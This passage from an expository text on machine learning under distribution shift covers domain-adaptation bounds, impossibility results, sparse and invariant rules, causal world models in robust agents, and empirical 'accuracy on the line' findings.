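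Suppose we can accept a deployment error of 5% and the ratio at 5% is 0.1. If the inputs that a rule gets wrong make up at least 5% of deployment, they must make up at least 0.5% of training. So a rule with a training risk below 0.5% has a deployment risk below 5%, as long as the correct labels are the same in both. If we also accept a 5% chance of an unlucky sample, the standard formula gives about fourteen times as many examples for a training risk of 0.5% as for the 5% that would be enough without the shift.

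The definition ignores sets rarer than $\varepsilon$, so it tolerates small gaps in the training data. If 1% of deployment photographs had a yellow pixel and the rest followed the training distribution, the ratio at $\varepsilon = 5\%$ would be about 0.81. If every deployment photograph had one, the ratio would be zero and there would be no guarantee. Aaronson and colleagues acknowledge that the ratio is realistically zero in most cases of practical interest, because deployed systems receive inputs that never occurred in training.

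### Comparing distributions through a hypothesis class

The weight ratio considers every possible set of inputs, but a learner with a limited hypothesis class can make only certain mistakes. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, used this fact to prove a bound that does not require the same inputs to occur in both places. For every hypothesis $h$ in a class $\mathcal{H}$,

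$$R_Q(h)\;\le\;R_P(h)+D_{\mathcal{H}}(P,Q)+\lambda$$

- $R_P(h)$ is the risk under the training distribution.
- $D_{\mathcal{H}}(P,Q)$ is the divergence between the two input distributions. Take any two hypotheses in the class and compare how often they disagree with each other under $P$ and under $Q$. The divergence is the largest difference that any pair produces.
- $\lambda$ is the best joint error, the lowest value of $R_P(h^*)+R_Q(h^*)$ that any single hypothesis $h^*$ in the class achieves.

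If the training risk is 2%, the divergence is 10 points and the best joint error is 3%, the deployment risk is at most 15%.

The proof compares $h$ with the best joint hypothesis $h^*$. In deployment, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree at most $D_{\mathcal{H}}$ more often in deployment than in training. In training, they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, which happens at most $R_P(h)+R_P(h^*)$ of the time. Adding these up gives the bound.

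A developer can estimate the divergence without labels, for example by training a classifier to tell training inputs from deployment inputs and measuring its accuracy. The best joint error is harder to estimate, and *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that measuring it usually takes some labelled data from deployment. Someone adapting a spam filter to a new user can compare the new mail with the old, but has to assume that the users mostly agree about what spam is.

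In the pixel example, the best joint error is zero, because "cat" is right everywhere. But the divergence has its maximum value of 1, because the rules "cat" and "cat XOR yellow pixel" never disagree in training and always disagree in deployment. The bound must therefore allow a deployment risk of 100%, since it covers every hypothesis in the class and the XOR rule is wrong on every deployment photograph. Restricting the class to rules that use a single feature would not reduce the divergence, because "always dog" and "cat if the pixel is yellow" also agree on every training photograph and disagree on every deployment photograph.

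### Assumptions that no learner can do without

The bound holds for any method of choosing $h$, and *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proved that, in general, no method can avoid one of its terms. The learner in that paper gets labelled examples from $P$ and unlabelled inputs from $Q$, and must answer every input (the result does not cover learners that may refuse to answer). A small divergence and a small best joint error are enough together, as the bound shows, but covariate shift plus only one of them is not enough. For any learner and any sample sizes, some task satisfies both of those assumptions and yet, with probability at least one half, the learner is wrong on at least half of the deployment cases.

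Their constructions work for papayas. Let softness run from 0 to 1, and let each hypothesis call a papaya tasty if its softness is below some threshold. Suppose that none of the island's papayas are tasty and that their softness is always an odd number of thousandths, while the softness of a shop's papayas is always an even number of thousandths. Two thresholds disagree only about the papayas between them, and any such interval contains nearly the same share of each group, so the divergence is only about 0.002. Covariate shift holds whether all of the shop's papayas are tasty or none are, because no softness occurs in both places. The learner has the same data in both cases, so by the pairing argument from the no-free-lunch theorems, it must be wrong about at least half of the shop's papayas in one of them.

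Now suppose the island has papayas of almost every softness. These are tasty below 0.85, not tasty from 0.85 to 0.95, and tasty again above 0.95. The shop stocks only papayas above 0.95, none with exactly the same softness as an island papaya. If all of the shop's papayas are tasty, the best joint error is 10%, and if none are, it is 5%. But the divergence between the island and the shop is 0.95, and the learner again cannot tell which case it is in.

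Reweighting can do great harm here. Ordinary empirical risk minimisation picks the threshold 0.85, which is wrong about only 5% of the island's papayas, so it calls everything in the shop "not tasty". A reweighted learner uses only island papayas above 0.95 and calls everything in the shop "tasty". Labels that neither learner was given determine which one is right about every papaya in the shop and which is wrong about all of them.

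These worlds are contrived, because a tiny difference in softness can reverse a papaya's taste. A learner could assume that papayas of nearly equal softness taste alike, but that would be another assumption about the environment. If the same inputs kept recurring, a learner could at least reuse their labels under covariate shift. But *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David and Urner, 2012) shows that even under very strong assumptions about the two distributions, the total sample needed grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. Most of that sample can be unlabelled deployment inputs, which are often easy to collect.

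Some developers try to reduce the divergence by training a network to represent inputs from $P$ and $Q$ in the same way. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) shows that matching the inputs in this way and keeping the training error low do not guarantee transfer if the correct labelling rules for $P$ and $Q$ differ. Corfield notes in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* that, in the extreme case, mapping every input to a single point makes the two distributions identical but leaves no information for telling the classes apart.

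### Rules that depend on few features

A change in the pixel cannot mislead a rule that ignores the pixel. Aaronson and colleagues turn this observation into a theorem that lets $P$ and $Q$ differ completely on irrelevant features. It assumes that

- each input is a list of $n$ features, and the true rule $f$ depends on at most $k$ of them;
- the learner considers only rules that depend on at most $k$ features, called *$k$-sparse* rules;
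- for any fixed choice of $k$ features, these rules have a VC dimension (a measure of a class's flexibility) of at most $d$;
- the learned rule $h$ gets every training example right.

Let $A$ be the set of features that $h$ or $f$ uses, and let $C$ be a fixed constant. If the number of training examples is at least

$$m\;\ge\;C\,\frac{d+k\ln n}{\varepsilon}\,\ln\frac{1}{\delta\varepsilon}$$

then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every such $h$ has a risk of at most $\varepsilon$ under every $Q$ that gives the features in $A$ the same joint distribution as $P$ does.

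The proof starts with a classical result from 1989 that every rule fitting this many examples has a risk of at most $\varepsilon$ under $P$. The term $k\ln n$ appears because the learner may search over all choices of $k$ features, of which there are at most $n^k$. Whether $h$ and $f$ disagree about an input depends only on the features in $A$. Those features have the same joint distribution under $P$ and $Q$, so $h$ and $f$ disagree equally often under both.

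Searching among many features adds only a small term, $k\ln n$. With a million features and $k=10$, this term is about 138, and doubling the number of features adds only about 7.

The training and deployment distributions must agree on every feature that either the true rule or the learned rule uses. Suppose the true rule is $f(x)=x_1$, and $x_2$ is 0 throughout training and 1 throughout deployment. The learned rule $h(x)=x_1\oplus x_2$, where $\oplus$ is XOR, fits the training data perfectly but is always wrong in deployment, even if $x_1$ has the same distribution in both. If the theorem required agreement only on the features of $f$, it would wrongly imply that $h$ transfers.

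A learned rule can also fail to transfer when each feature is as frequent in deployment as in training but the joint distribution of the features changes. Suppose half the photographs show waterbirds and half show water, in both training and deployment, but bird and background match in every training photograph and in only half of the deployment ones. The rule "waterbird if there is water" fits the training data and depends on one feature, but is wrong half the time in deployment. Like the bias towards simple functions, a preference for few features does not protect against such a shortcut.

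The guarantee covers every sparse rule that fits, so the learner does not need to know which features the true rule uses. But a developer needs that information to tell whether a particular deployment is covered, and usually does not have it.

Aaronson and colleagues also relax the conditions. If the weight ratio on the features in $A$ is at least $r$, and no rule in the class is perfect, the bound becomes

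$$R_Q(h)\;\le\;\frac{\mathrm{opt}+\lambda}{r}+\varepsilon$$

where $\mathrm{opt}$ is the lowest training risk that any sparse rule achieves, and $\lambda$ is again the best joint error. In this version, $A$ contains the features of $h$ and of the best joint rule. For example, with $\mathrm{opt}=2\%$, $\lambda=5\%$, $r=0.5$ and $\varepsilon=1\%$, the deployment risk is at most 15%. The required sample now grows with $1/(r\varepsilon)^2$.

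### Grue and the choice of features

Aaronson and colleagues treat Goodman's riddle as the task of predicting whether a stone is green or blue from two features, the time and whether the stone is an emerald or a sapphire. The rule "emeralds are green and sapphires are blue" depends only on the type of stone. The grue-like rule, which reverses the colours from 2030 onward, also depends on the time, so a learner restricted to one feature cannot choose it. Every deployment case after 2030 has a time that never occurred in training, but the first rule ignores time, so the theorem applies as long as the mix of emeralds and sapphires stays the same.

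Goodman's objection about vocabulary also applies to lists of features. Corfield defines an "emeraphire" as an emerald observed before a certain date or a sapphire not observed before then. If the data had a column for emeraphires instead of emeralds, the grue-like rule would need one feature and the green rule two, so the theorem would favour the grue-like rule.

Aaronson and colleagues explicitly assume that experience arrives through distinguished features, such as sight and hearing. Corfield's chapter gives a reason to trust some lists of features more than others. People who collect data already know a good deal about what matters. Someone modelling running speed records age, height and weight, not the number of whorls on a fingerprint. We would be much less confident in any prediction from the same numbers if their headings were meaningless. For emeralds, nothing we know about minerals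 and optics suggests a way for the date of first observation to affect the colour. This seems to explain correctly why we trust "green", but the justification then comes from what people knew before they collected the data, not from the theorem.

The theorem also requires features at the right level of abstraction. In the pixel example, "cat" is a single feature, but a camera supplies only pixels, and no small set of pixels separates cats from dogs.

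Aaronson and colleagues answer a milder form of the objection, which concerns arbitrary coordinates. Suppose that a rule depends on how far north something is. The rule uses one input if the data record distances north and east, but two if they record distances along the diagonals. The first layer of a neural network often mixes its inputs in this way. Aaronson and colleagues therefore define a *subspace junta*, a rule of the form $f(x)=g(Wx)$, where the matrix $W$ reduces the $n$ inputs to $k$ weighted sums. The training and deployment distributions now have to agree only within the subspace spanned by the weighted sums that $h$ and $f$ use, and rotating the coordinates doesn't affect this condition.

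This freedom requires more data, because the bound on the VC dimension now grows in proportion to $n$ instead of its logarithm. Aaronson and colleagues show that this growth is unavoidable. The function $g$ also needs limits. If $g$ is a single fixed wave that alternates between 0 and 1, changing the direction of $W$ is enough to fit any labels on arbitrarily many suitably chosen points, so the VC dimension is infinite. Classifiers built from ReLU networks of limited size avoid this problem.

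The reply works for rotations and other linear changes, but Goodman's change of vocabulary is not linear. The emeraphire column matches the emerald column before the date and reverses it afterwards. Once someone has recorded that column, the grue-like rule depends on a single direction, so preferring subspace juntas favours it just as preferring sparse rules did.

### Predicting incomes in California and Texas

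Aaronson and colleagues also looked for a link between sparsity and transfer in real data. They used 2024 US census survey data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, training on 81,451 people in California and testing on 58,797 in Texas. The data had 711 columns, 287 of which came from the standard set of features for this task. The model was a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the columns into a probability, with a penalty that sets many weights to exactly zero. Varying the penalty changed how many columns the model used. The table gives some results, averaged over five random splits of the California data. Balanced accuracy is the average of the model's accuracy on high earners and its accuracy on everyone else.

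| Columns used | Balanced accuracy on held-out Californians | Balanced accuracy on Texans |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 311 | 87.7% | 86.5% |
| 604 | 87.7% | 85.4% |
| 701 | 87.7% | 79.0% |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

Accuracy in Texas peaked at about 102 columns and then fell by more than nine points, while accuracy on held-out Californians hardly changed. A developer with data only from California would have had no warning of the drop. The larger models used columns whose frequencies differed more between the two states, which fits the theory.

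Aaronson and colleagues present this as an association, not a test of the theorem. They compared the columns one at a time, whereas the theorem concerns joint distributions, and they did not know which features the true rule uses. The number of columns also cannot fully explain the result. From the second-to-last row of the table to the last, the model used only about one more column but lost 1.7 points in Texas. The weaker penalty in the last row allowed larger weights, so how heavily a model relies on a shifting feature may matter as much as whether it uses that feature.

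## Causal structure that holds across environments

Data from several states, unlike data from California alone, might have shown which columns would mislead an income model in Texas, because a relationship that differs between two states will probably differ in a third. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with pictures of cows and camels. In one country, 80% of the pictures of cows might show green pasture, and in another 90%. A classifier trained on all the pictures together can use the pasture as a shortcut. But the change from 80% to 90% shows that the link between cows and pasture depends on where the pictures were taken, whereas cows have the same shape in both countries. Developers usually shuffle their data before training, which discards this evidence.

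Causal relationships are good candidates for links that stay the same. A *mechanism* is the process by which a variable's direct causes produce it. Rain makes crops grow in the same way whatever happens to the price of grain. If a mechanism stays fixed while other things vary, a rule based on it carries over without any assumption about how those other things will change. (It may still need an assumption about the shape of the relationship, for instance if deployment brings more rain than any year in the training data.)

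### Testing every set of predictors

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this idea into a statistical procedure called *invariant causal prediction*. Its input is a set of measurements of a target $Y$ and some candidate predictors, grouped by environment. It assumes that for some set of predictors $S^*$, $Y$ depends on $S^*$ in the same way in every environment, with the same distribution of random noise. The direct causes of $Y$ form such a set if the environments differ only through changes to other variables, not to $Y$ itself, and no hidden variable interferes. The procedure has three steps:

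1. Take every subset of the candidates, including the empty set, and fit a rule that predicts $Y$ from it.
2. Reject the subset if the fitted rule or the spread of its errors differs between environments by more than chance would explain, say at the 5% level.
3. Output the variables that belong to every surviving subset.

The output then contains nothing outside $S^*$, with a probability of at least 95%. This is because $S^*$ is one of the subsets tested and survives with at least that probability. If it survives, every variable in the output must belong to it.

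One of their examples compares gene activity in ordinary cells and in cells where experimenters had disabled another gene. The activity of the gene YMR321C varied more in the altered cells, which rules out the empty set. Once they took the activity of a second gene, YPL273W, into account, the two groups no longer differed significantly. The method therefore outputs either YPL273W or nothing, depending on whether some subset without YPL273W also passes the test.

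The procedure is deliberately cautious, and with only one environment it names no causes because nothing can rule out the empty set. Splitting one dataset at random doesn't help, because the halves have the same distribution. The data can be split by a variable that $Y$ cannot affect, such as one measured earlier, but splitting by a consequence of $Y$ can destroy the stable relationship. The search also takes a lot of computation, since thirty candidates have more than a billion subsets. Images have many thousands of pixels, which makes the search far larger, and none of those pixels is a cause of the animal in the picture.

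### A correlation that changes strength

Arjovsky and colleagues give an example with one cause and one effect of the target. To make it concrete, let $X_1$ be rainfall, $Y$ the harvest and $X_2$ the grain in a barn, each measured as a departure from its average:

$$X_1 = N(0,\sigma^2),\qquad Y = X_1 + N(0,\sigma^2),\qquad X_2 = Y + N(0,1)$$

Each $N(0,v)$ is a separate random noise term with mean zero and variance $v$. The two training environments differ only in $\sigma^2$, which is 10 in one and 20 in the other. The table shows the weights that best predict the harvest in each.

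| Predictors used | Best weights when $\sigma^2=10$ | Best weights when $\sigma^2=20$ |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 1 | 1 |
| Barn | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| Rain and barn | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.048 and 0.952 |

Only the rule based on rain alone is the same in both environments. The weight on the barn changes, which exposes it as unstable.

Ordinary training on equal amounts of data from both environments gives the rule $0.06X_1+0.94X_2$. Its mean squared error is 0.94, compared with 15 for a rule that uses rain alone, so empirical risk minimisation strongly favours using the barn. Suppose a neighbour then stores 100 units of grain in the barn. The harvest does not change, but the rule's prediction rises by 94.

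Invariant causal prediction would not select rain here either, because it requires the noise in the harvest to have the same variance in both environments, and the variance is 10 in one and 20 in the other.

### Invariant risk minimisation

Arjovsky and colleagues proposed a weaker requirement. *Invariant risk minimisation* looks for a representation of the inputs for which one final prediction rule is the best possible in every training environment at once. The amount of noise may vary, as long as the best prediction doesn't. Solving this problem exactly is hard, so their practical version trains a single function $f$ to minimise

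$$\sum_e R^e(f)\;+\;\lambda\sum_e\left(\frac{d}{dw}\,R^e(w f)\Big|_{w=1}\right)^{2}$$

Here $R^e$ is the risk in training environment $e$ (mean squared error in the harvest example), and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty measures whether multiplying all of $f$'s predictions by a number slightly different from 1 would reduce the error in some environment. If it would, $f$ is not the best rule there. Training needs examples labelled by environment and produces one rule for use everywhere.

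For the rule that ordinary training found, the derivative is about 0.59 in the first environment and −0.59 in the second. Slightly smaller predictions would reduce the error in the first environment, and slightly larger ones would reduce it in the second. Only two linear rules have a penalty of zero in both environments. One uses rain alone, and the other always predicts an average harvest. Always predicting the average gives a larger error, so training with a strong enough penalty selects the rule that uses rain alone.

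The rain rule has a lower total than the ordinary rule only if $\lambda$ is above about 41. A developer who did not know the equations could not calculate this threshold and would have to choose $\lambda$ in some other way.

Arjovsky and colleagues also considered minimising the worst error over the training environments. They show that this amounts to ordinary training with the environments reweighted, so the resulting rule would still use the barn. That rule protects against values of $\sigma^2$ between 10 and 20, whereas the rain rule remains the best stable rule at any value.

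### How many environments are enough

Arjovsky and colleagues proved that, for linear problems, a rule that is invariant across sufficiently varied training environments is invariant across all the environments their theory allows. With $d$ inputs and an $r$-dimensional representation, the theorem requires about $d-r+d/r$ training environments. For 100 inputs, that is 199 environments if the representation has one dimension and 100 if it has ten. Arjovsky and colleagues call this requirement pessimistic, since two environments are often enough in practice, as in the harvest example.

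Too few environments can mislead a learner. Suppose that pictures of cows and camels contain two shortcuts, background and lighting. In one country the background matches the animal in 80% of pictures and the lighting in 90%, and in the other country these figures are swapped. Cows and camels are equally common, and the two features are otherwise unrelated. Each shortcut alone changes strength between the countries, but the number of features that point to "cow" is equally predictive in both. When both point to "cow", the animal is a cow 97.3% of the time in either country, and when only one does, it is a cow half the time. The count is therefore invariant across the training environments, even though it uses no feature of the animal itself. Adding a third country where each feature matches 90% of the time would break this invariance, because the 97.3% would become 98.8%.

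Some decision problems have a structure that reduces the number of training environments needed. In a *block* Markov decision process, each observation comes from exactly one underlying state, and the environments share the same states and dynamics but produce different observations from them. Lyle (2022), in *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics*, divides what produces an observation into a causal part and a spurious part. One of Lyle's tasks uses a simulated running cheetah, shown from two camera angles for training and a third for evaluation. In such problems two or three environments can be enough, because changing the camera angle alters every feature that depends on it, however many pixels are involved.

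Arjovsky and colleagues could not prove a similar guarantee for non-linear rules, and *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) shows why one is hard to get. It constructs a rule that agrees with the best invariant rule on all but a small share $p$ of the training cases. Only that share can make the rule's error rate vary between environments, so the variance is at most $p^2/4$. If $p$ is 1%, the standard deviation is at most half a percentage point. Training that penalises differences in error between environments would therefore barely penalise this rule. Yet the rule can be entirely wrong on the inputs where the two rules disagree, which may be common in deployment.

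More training environments would not remove the need for an assumption either. The theory covers only environments in which the average of $Y$, given its direct causes, stays the same. Data can show that this held in the environments a developer sampled. But every environment sampled before 2030 fits both "green" and "grue", and expecting the next environment to resemble them is itself an induction.

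### Comparisons with ordinary training

Arjovsky and colleagues tested their method on red and green handwritten digits, in a task like the one Marty and colleagues used. They flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so a rule based on shape could be right at most 75% of the time. Colour agreed with the label in 80% of the images in one training environment, 90% in the other, and 10% in the test environment.

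Invariant risk minimisation did poorly in later tests on this kind of task. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports that when the colours were reversed, ordinary training was right 21.1% of the time and invariant risk minimisation 21.5%. Both did much worse than a coin toss, so they relied mainly on colour. The paper's own method reached 59.9%. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) used the original code on its own coloured digits and found no case where invariant risk minimisation beat ordinary training, though removing the colour from the images worked perfectly. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reversed the roles, making colour stable and shape unstable. The practical version's failures were most visible there, which suggests that the penalty does not reliably find whichever feature is stable.

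Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of the four people who had proposed invariant risk minimisation, ran the broadest comparison. For *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), they built DomainBed, a test suite of seven datasets that each contain several environments. They compared nine methods under three ways of choosing a method's settings. Ordinary empirical risk minimisation, carefully implemented, matched the state of the art on all seven datasets.

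They also argue that a method is incomplete without a way to choose its settings. In the coloured-digit training data, for example, colour predicts the label correctly 85% of the time on average, and shape 75%. A developer who picks the $\lambda$ that does best on held-out images from the training environments will therefore pick one that leads the network to use colour.

*Finding lost DG* (Li, Gouk and Hospedales, 2022) explains the mixed results of special methods as a trade-off between training error and the complexity of the learned rule. It recommends ordinary training with a penalty on complexity, and choosing settings by holding out one environment at a time. Its DomainBed results support this. The advice is sensible when deployment resembles the held-out environments, but it would fail on the coloured digits, because colour predicts the label better than shape does in both training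 environments.

*Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) suggests that special penalties hurt performance by raising the training error, and proposes minimising the penalty only among solutions with the lowest training error that training can reach. This could help where several rules fit equally well, but it would exclude the rain rule, whose training error is 16 times that of the rule with the barn. A stable rule sometimes predicts worse in training, and a developer who chooses it has to accept the higher error before knowing whether the rule will do better in deployment.

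### Reading a causal model off an agent's choices

These methods try to use causal structure to get a rule that transfers. Other work starts from an agent that already transfers and proves that the agent must contain causal structure. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers an agent that makes one decision and receives a *utility*, a number that depends on the decision and the state of the environment. The decision does not affect the environment. A shift is an *intervention*, such as forcing a variable to a fixed value or moving every value by the same amount. The agent is told which shift has occurred and chooses a policy without further training. Its regret is how far its expected utility falls short of the best policy's.

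They prove that if the agent has zero regret under every mixture of such interventions, then in almost all environments its choices determine the complete causal model of the variables that affect the utility, including which variables cause which and with what probabilities. The agent does not need to observe these variables.

The proof recovers the model by finding where the agent's decision changes. Suppose a trader must book either many lorries or few before a harvest, and earns 1 for the right choice and 0 for the wrong one. We know these payoffs but not how rain affects the harvest.

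1. Tell the trader that rain is certain. The trader books many lorries, so a good harvest is more likely than not, but we do not yet know its probability, $p$.
2. Now offer a mixture. With probability $q$, rain is certain and the harvest takes its course. Otherwise, someone destroys the crop. The probability of a good harvest is now $qp$.
3. Lower $q$ until the trader switches to few lorries. This happens when $qp=\tfrac12$. If the switch comes at $q=0.625$, then $p=0.8$.
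4. Repeat with a certain drought, this time mixing in a guaranteed good harvest. If this gives $p=0.4$, rain affects the harvest.
5. Repeat without fixing the weather. If the trader's choices imply a 60% chance of a good harvest, then rain must have a probability of 50%, since $0.5\times0.8+0.5\times0.4=0.6$.

The general proof repeats this step, working back from the utility through its causes. The proof also works approximately for imperfect agents. A trader with a regret of up to 0.05 might switch anywhere between $q=0.594$ and $q=0.656$, which would put our estimate of $p$ between 0.76 and 0.84. For small regrets, the error in the recovered model grows in proportion to the regret, and weak causal links may be lost. Conversely, Richens and Everitt show that an accurate causal model is enough to find good policies under these shifts.

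The result limits what training on a fixed dataset can achieve. Suppose a system must diagnose a disease from a symptom and adjust to known changes in how common either one is. The correct adjustment depends on whether the disease causes the symptom or the reverse. Even unlimited data on how often the two occur together cannot determine the direction of causation without further assumptions, although unlabelled data from the new environment sometimes can.

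The theorem assumes the agent is told about each shift, but its conclusion also holds for agents that are not told, as in deployment. An agent that copes without this information could also cope with it, by ignoring it, so it must contain the same model. A more serious restriction is that the agent must do well under interventions on every variable in the environment. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that handles fewer shifts to contain only part of the model. They also expect the result to extend to decisions that affect the environment, and Matteo Ceriscioli and Karthika Mohan proved such an extension in 2025.

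### Agents that can pursue many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, keep the environment fixed and vary the goal. Their agent sees the full state of a finite Markov decision process in which every state is reachable from every other. It can pursue sequences of up to $n$ sub-goals, and its probability of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible. They prove that its policy determines an estimate $\hat{T}$ of every transition probability $T$, with

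$$|\hat{T}-T|\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{2\,T(1-T)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Suppose a robot's attempt to open a door succeeds 70% of the time. For its next 100 attempts, we let the robot choose between two goals: succeeding at most $r$ times, or succeeding more than $r$ times. It must commit to one with its first action. When $r$ is small, "more than $r$" is the better choice. As we raise $r$, a robot that always chooses optimally switches to "at most $r$" at $r=70$, so we can infer the 70% success rate from where it switches.

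With $n=201$ and $\delta=0.1$, the error for a transition with probability 0.5 is at most about 5.3 percentage points. For a transition with probability 0.1%, the bound is about 0.33 points, more than three times the probability itself. An agent can therefore be competent at long tasks and still badly misestimate the probability of rare events, which may matter most after deployment. The bound does not cover agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Richens and colleagues show that such an agent can be optimal even if its policy reveals nothing about the transition probabilities.

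A further experiment tested the idea in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's conditions, but the recovered models still had low average error. The error fell as the agents learned to pursue longer sequences.

Adapting to new goals requires less causal knowledge than adapting to new environments. If two variables always change together, an agent can plan well without knowing the causal direction between them. Once something interferes with one of the variables, the agent needs to know which one drives the other.

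### Agents that are not told where they are

Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, drop the assumption that the agent knows which environment it is in. The agent has to infer this from what happens as it acts, and keep what it learns in memory. Suppose that good policies in two environments pass through the same state, but no action there is right in both. Yamin and colleagues prove that an agent that does nearly as well as possible in both environments must reach that state with a different memory in each.

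They also quantify how different the memories must be. Suppose every good policy reaches the shared state, a wrong action there reduces the reward by 1, and the agent's reward is within 0.1 of the optimum in each environment. If we ignore discounting, someone who saw only the agent's memory could tell two equally likely environments apart at least 90% of the time.

The memory need not contain a full model of either environment, because one remembered fact, such as "the controls are reversed", could be enough to choose well. Yamin and colleagues therefore prove a second result under a stronger condition. If the memory is good enough to predict the value of extra goals that each test a single step, it also contains enough information to reconstruct the local transition probabilities.

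The experiment used a corridor that ends in a fork, with the goal at the end of one arm. In half of the episodes, the controls for up and down were swapped. An agent without memory succeeded 19% of the time, although always committing to one arm would have given 50%. An agent that saw its last three steps succeeded 88% of the time, and two agents with recurrent networks, which carry information forward from step to step, succeeded 75% and 78% of the time. On the first visit to the fork, no agent's internal state could reveal whether the controls were swapped, because the agent had not yet received any evidence of it. On later visits, a simple classifier could detect the swap from the memory of the agents that had one, with 97% to 100% accuracy.

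### Whether training produces such an agent

These theorems all assume an agent that already performs well and show what it must contain. They don't establish how likely training is to produce such an agent. In the fork experiment, Yamin and colleagues also trained a recurrent agent whose input included whether the controls were swapped. Although it had all the information it needed, it succeeded only 78% of the time, while a simpler network with the same information succeeded every time. Richens and Everitt acknowledge that although training across many environments gives an agent an incentive to learn a causal model, the agent cannot learn one that its training data do not determine.

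Good test performance is not enough to apply the theorems either, because they require low regret across a whole family of shifts or goals, and a developer can usually test only a few. Deployment may also bring a change from outside the family, such as new variables or selection bias, which Richens and Everitt mention as shifts that interventions do not naturally represent. The start-up with the blood test had selection bias. Its healthy cases were all students because of how it had chosen its samples, not because anything had intervened on the causes of the disease.

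## How accuracy changes after a shift, as measured

When training and deployment differ a lot, the bounds on error after a distribution shift allow almost any result. In measurements, however, a model's accuracy on the old data predicts its accuracy on the new data almost exactly for many shifts. Several of the exceptions come from medicine, where mistakes can cause serious harm.

### Rebuilt test sets and a straight line

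When Recht and colleagues rebuilt the ImageNet test set, every model lost accuracy, but the models stayed in almost the same order. The best one fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, a much older network, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. A straight line summarises the results:

$$\text{new accuracy} \approx 1.11 \times \text{old accuracy} - 20.2\%$$

On CIFAR-10 the slope was 1.69, so each point gained on the old test set was worth about 1.7 points on the new one.

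The size of the drop depended on how the team chose the pictures. At least ten paid workers looked at each candidate and selected it if it showed the named object. In the main test set, workers selected the average picture 73% of the time, close to the 71% for the original pictures, and models lost 11.8 points on average. In a second set, workers selected the average picture 85% of the time, and models lost 3.2 points. In a third, the selection rate was 93%, and accuracy rose by 2.1 points. All three sets had correct labels and came from the same source.

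Logan Engstrom and colleagues argued in 2020 that much of the original drop came from noise in these percentages. Because so few workers judged each picture, some unclear pictures score well by luck, so a set that matches the original on measured scores is somewhat harder.

Recht and colleagues also offered a simple model of why the results fall on a line. Each picture has a difficulty $\tau$, and the difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. Each classifier $j$ has a single skill $s_j$ and is right about a picture with probability $\Phi(s_j-\tau)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Averaging over the pictures gives

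$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy}_j)=\frac{s_j-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}$$

Two test sets differ only in $\mu$ and $\sigma$, so on this scale, called the probit scale, accuracy on one set is a linear function of accuracy on the other. Suppose the new pictures are harder and lower every model's accuracy by 0.4 on the probit scale. A model with 84.1% accuracy then falls to 72.6%, while one with 97.7% falls only to 94.5%. Better models lose fewer percentage points, although the drop on the probit scale is the same for all of them.

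The model is only an illustration, and it assumes that a single number describes each classifier. If accuracy after a shift also depends on a second ability, such as ignoring the background, two classifiers that were equally accurate before the shift can differ in accuracy after it.

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for such lines across many more shifts. They trained more than 3,000 models, including deep networks and older methods such as nearest neighbours, and tested each on held-out data from its training distribution and on data from a different distribution. The table gives some of their results. $R^2$ is the share of the variation between models that a straight line on the probit scale accounts for.

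| Training data | New data | Models | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | A rebuilt test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | The test set of Recht and colleagues | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, scored on the worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, with earlier training on ImageNet | Cameras in new places | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, without earlier training | Cameras in new places | 63 | 0.536 |

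Changing a network's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line relating its ordinary accuracy to its accuracy on the new data, but rarely off it. For these shifts, then, changes that improved the first also improved the second. This may help explain why Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found no special method that clearly beat ordinary training.

A developer can use the line to choose between two models, but not to predict how accurate either will be after a shift. The line's slope and height differ from one shift to the next, and measuring them requires labelled data from the new distribution.

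### Equal in testing, different in deployment

Miller and colleagues also found shifts where accuracy before and after the shift did not follow a linear trend. In Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals, models decide whether a patch contains tumour. The test images come from a hospital that contributed no training images and stains its slides differently. Among models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50%, which is chance level, to 95%. Averaging each model's results over ten training runs did not remove the spread.

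Alexander D'Amour and colleagues named this problem *underspecification* in 2020. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from $P$ but differ in deployment. Which of these models a developer gets depends on the learner's inductive bias, and sometimes only on the random seed that sets its starting weights.

Language models have the same problem. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) cites an experiment in which copies of BERT, an early language model, were trained with different random seeds to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies scored about the same on the standard test, but their scores varied widely on a second test in which common shortcuts give wrong answers.

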